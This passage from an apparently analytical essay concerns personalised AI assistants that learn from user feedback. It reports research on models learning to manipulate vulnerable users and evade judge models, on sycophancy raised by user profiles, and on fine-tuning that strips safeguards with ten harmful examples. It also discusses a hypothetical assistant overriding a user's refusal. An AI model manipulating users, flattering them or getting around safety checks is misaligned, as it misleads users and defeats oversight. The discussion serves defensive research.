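Having the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people, but not all. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case in which a person can move from one state of mind to another but can't move back. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the long-run average reward afterwards is higher than any available without it. But a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the click. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid this.

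Nothing in the mathematics separates good influence from bad. Suppose we replace the conspiracy theories with piano practice, which a child hates at first and later loves. The numbers could stay the same, but many people would now want the assistant to encourage her. An assistant whose objective blocks all influence would be a poor teacher or therapist.

The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the system knows how people's preferences would change. Several objectives also require a definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for an assistant that someone uses every day. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences should count.

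*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether language models learn to influence people in this way. Models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulative ways to earn good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. A personalised system could make this problem worse, because it already has a profile of each user and its average behaviour may look fine.

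### What changed over five days

Ruth may have come to like long answers because her father enjoyed them or because the system gave her persuasive ones for months, and a record of her choices can't show which. To measure a system's influence, researchers need to compare similar people who use different systems.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Tailored to you*, with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a description based on a survey they had completed beforehand. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much more personalised than the ordinary one.

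Most of the effects the researchers looked for did not appear. Closeness to the chatbot averaged 4.22 in the survey group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.16 in the control group. Personalisation also made no clear difference to how much people said they had disclosed, how many impossible suggestions they accepted, or whether they regretted sharing information. Ratings of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and creepiness did not clearly differ either.

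Closeness, perceived competence and usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated use, but every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't rule out other explanations, such as answering the same questions every day.

The number of personal details people revealed grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group's average (3.34) was not clearly higher than the control group's (3.04) after correction for multiple comparisons. People in the memory group also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a separate task. Both results come from exploratory analyses, so they need repeating.

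After the study, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group showed no such decline and was significantly more comfortable than the control group about asking experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation.

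People in both personalised groups were also less willing to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session. The researchers suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. This can't easily explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. The researchers also note that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to personalise, which may explain why people were less willing to follow their advice.

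The study offers some reassurance about short-term use, but it provides little evidence about the influence that Carroll and colleagues describe. The researchers designed it to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones that build up over months. They also personalised the chatbots only through prompts and did not train any model on users' reactions, so no model could learn which kinds of influence earned better feedback.

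Earlier research is mixed too. Akbulut and colleagues cite a longer trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which an AI's access to past chats had no effect on how appealing people found the AI or on their social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see it as a friend and as conscious. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising political arguments had only a small effect on persuasion, while Matz and colleagues found that matching messages to people's psychological profiles made them significantly more persuasive.

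### Does knowing the user make a model agree more?

Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user when she is wrong or when the question calls for an independent view. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three forms in assistants with memory. The assistant may accept a false statement, confirm a memory that isn't in its records, or defer too readily to the user's values.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measured inappropriate agreement, defined as supporting a claim, preference or self-assessment that the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, each message designed to elicit agreement from a model. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human reviewers' grades about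 92% of the time.

Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Personal conversations also raised it, even when they came from someone other than the user, whereas long analytical texts lowered it slightly. Something about personal conversations therefore seems to make models more agreeable in general. Neither the length of the input nor a match between the profile and the user's views explains the effect.

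This result shows that personal information can cause sycophancy, but not how often it does in ordinary use, where fewer messages invite it. The effect also varies between models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models generally agreed with users more when they had memory profiles, but Llama 4 Scout didn't, possibly because it was bad at building profiles. Information about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either. The researchers suggest that models often personalise by mirroring the user's views, and recommend methods that do more than mirror.

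Training on a user's feedback could add to the effect if people reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this in three collections of human comparisons. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where agreeing was appropriate, so the data only weakly support the idea that people generally teach models to flatter them.

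The averages combine very different results, though. For false claims about morals or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. In pooled data, people who want correction can offset people who want agreement, but when a model is trained on one person's feedback, nobody else's preferences can offset theirs.

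Training on an AI judge's scores can also make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into scoring rules, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the scores. After 1,000 steps, rules that emphasised a value produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed it. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones moved the results in both directions. Still, methods that write criteria for each user run this risk. If Ruth likes a supportive tone, a judge may start rewarding answers that tell her she is right.

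Sycophancy can in turn influence the user. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts, and longer exposure left them less satisfied with human company. A system might then record that the user increasingly prefers its advice, and offer more of it as a result.

### What feedback shouldn't change

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three levels of control, in which laws set restrictions that nobody can remove, providers add their own rules, and users adapt the model within those bounds. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. The proposal covers who should decide, but a developer still needs a way to keep a model within the bounds while it learns.

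One approach is to let feedback change how the system expresses something, but not whether it is true or safe. The line might fall as follows:

| Feedback the user keeps giving | What the system can learn | What it should refuse to learn |
|---|---|---|
| She complains about warnings | Keep warnings short and don't repeat them | Leave out a warning about a serious danger |
| She rejects answers that contradict her | Explain disagreements gently, with evidence | Confirm her false claims |
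| She likes praise for her writing | Begin with what works | Call a weak draft excellent |
| She chats for longer when it criticises her friends | Nothing | Turn her against them |

Training can cross this line unintentionally. Using artificial preferences, Dong and colleagues found that personalising a reward model can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning, an effect called the "personalisation tax". They tested only whether the reward model scored the safe or correct answer higher. They did not use these reward models to train a chatbot, so the results don't show how much worse its answers would have been.

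Even a preference that seems harmless can affect accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Friendliness was one of the six original preferences in Personalized Soups, and would be a natural option in a settings menu.

Deliberate attacks need very little data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues overcame the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the researchers weren't personalising it, but a continual system would collect more than ten messages from an active user within days.

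*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* warns about such attacks because SDPO's training signal doesn't reflect the user's motive. Suppose a user asks about the maximum dose of a medicine, and the model's answer includes a warning. She replies, "Stop adding warnings." If her reply lowers the probability of the warning's first word from 60% to 10%, the advantage is ln(0.10/0.60), about −1.8. The number is the same whether she is a pharmacist who knows the risks or someone planning to harm herself. The paper's main benchmarks cover following instructions, writing, maths, coding and knowledge, but not safety.

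As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt that the model uses to interpret the next message. The prompt might state that a complaint about tone is no reason to remove a serious warning. If the model then keeps the warning's probability at 60%, the advantage is zero and training leaves the warning alone. However, training changes the same model that interprets the feedback, so if the model's judgment gets worse, its protection against later attacks does too. A frozen copy of the original model could provide more stable protection, although it would keep any faults it started with.

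A developer can also build protected constraints into the reward by giving no points to an answer that breaks a safety rule. A safe answer that the user scores at 3 out of 10 then beats an unsafe one that she scores at 9. If the system only deducted 5 points for breaking the rule, the unsafe answer would still win by 4 points to 3. COPE already withholds reward in a similar way from answers that don't complete the task. This works only as well as the model that checks the answers, though, and Williams and colleagues' results suggest that a system can learn during training to get around a checker.

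### Why a safety test soon goes out of date

A developer normally tests a model before release and then gives everyone the same version. If the model keeps training on each user's feedback, the tested version soon stops being the one that people use. Suppose each daily update has a 0.1% chance of damaging a protected behaviour. The chance of at least one such update within a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{365} \approx 31\%$$

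With 100 million users, about 100,000 models would suffer this damage every day. Most of their users might never ask a question that exposes it.

A system still needs further tests even if its weights stay fixed. The 7-point rise in inappropriate agreement came from text in the prompt alone, so a new entry in a written memory can also change how a model behaves. A note such as "has medical training" might lead the model to give information it would otherwise withhold.

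Testing everything after every update would be impractical. Running Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 3,298 messages for 100 million users would take about 330 billion answers each time. A smaller test needs fewer answers but can miss rare failures. If a model passes all 300 questions in a randomly chosen set, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 1%. A service could run a short test after each update and a longer one when the model has changed a lot, but some dangerous changes may be small.

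The test should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version. If a service checks only against the previous version and accepts any update that lowers a safety score by no more than half a point, 20 updates could lower the score by 10 points without failing a test.

When a test finds a problem, the service can roll back to an earlier version. Storing 30 copies of a SPRInG adapter would take only about 186 MB per user, but rolling back also undoes legitimate changes. If the last safe copy of Ruth's model dates from May, she would lose the long answers it learned to write in June. The service could keep her feedback and retrain on it without the messages that caused the problem, if it can identify them. With a shared model like COPE's, a rollback would affect everyone who uses it.

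A system could give the user some control by asking her before an update. For example, it could say that she seems to want longer answers for reading aloud and ask whether to remember this. The SDPO researchers call for transparency and consent when a service learns from conversations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest building systems around what users endorse on reflection, and making it easy for users to find and remove information they have shared.

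Consent works better for written notes than for weights, because nobody can fully describe what a weight update will change. People may also approve requests without reading them if they see too many. And consent can't settle whether a system has influenced someone improperly, because Bob, once influenced, would gladly agree to more conspiracy theories. Asking users early on what kinds of influence they would accept would help, but this again gives priority to their initial preferences.

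### The case against strict limits

Strict limits can be paternalistic. Dong and colleagues point out that a fairly small group of researchers and organisations now decides what models should aim for, and see personalisation as a way to share that power more widely. Every fixed rule takes some of that power back from users. A nurse may have good reason to want drug doses without warnings, and a novelist may need a convincing villain. If the system refuses to learn these preferences, it puts a company's judgement of what these users need above their own, even though the company has never met them.

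Limits can also block changes that people have a right to make. A cautious system may treat someone who leaves a religion, takes up a dangerous sport or stops dieting as being under a bad influence. Even measuring sycophancy requires judging which claims need correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to reduce this problem by treating religious, moral and subjective claims separately from factual ones, but somebody still has to decide which claims are which.

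Personalisation itself can make a system more paternalistic. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example, without data, of a tired user who repeatedly refuses to write a report that night. The assistant knows from earlier chats that she is afraid of losing her job, so it treats each refusal as a reason to find a better way to persuade her. It is following what it has learned about her long-term interests, but it overrides what she says she wants.

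These objections are strongest against limits that protect a competent adult from her own choices, and much weaker against limits that protect other people. Ruth's approval doesn't make it acceptable for her assistant to help her deceive her father, for example. The objections also give little reason to let feedback change what the system presents as true, since a user can reject a correction and still decide for herself. A reasonable compromise is to keep the limits on harming others and on misstating facts fixed, and let users lift many of the others, but only deliberately. A pharmacist could turn off routine warnings in a setting, but the system shouldn't conclude from a few irritated replies that she wants them gone.

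Alice's rule about food is harder to classify because she set the limit herself. Enforcing it respects one of her choices and overrides another. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no explicit way to express preferences about how one's own preferences should change, and Alice's first request seems to depend on such a preference. When she made the rule, the assistant could have asked her how she would want to cancel it. She might have chosen a one-day waiting period, which would give a craving time to pass without delaying a real change of mind for long. The assistant would also have to avoid using that day to persuade her not to worry about her health.
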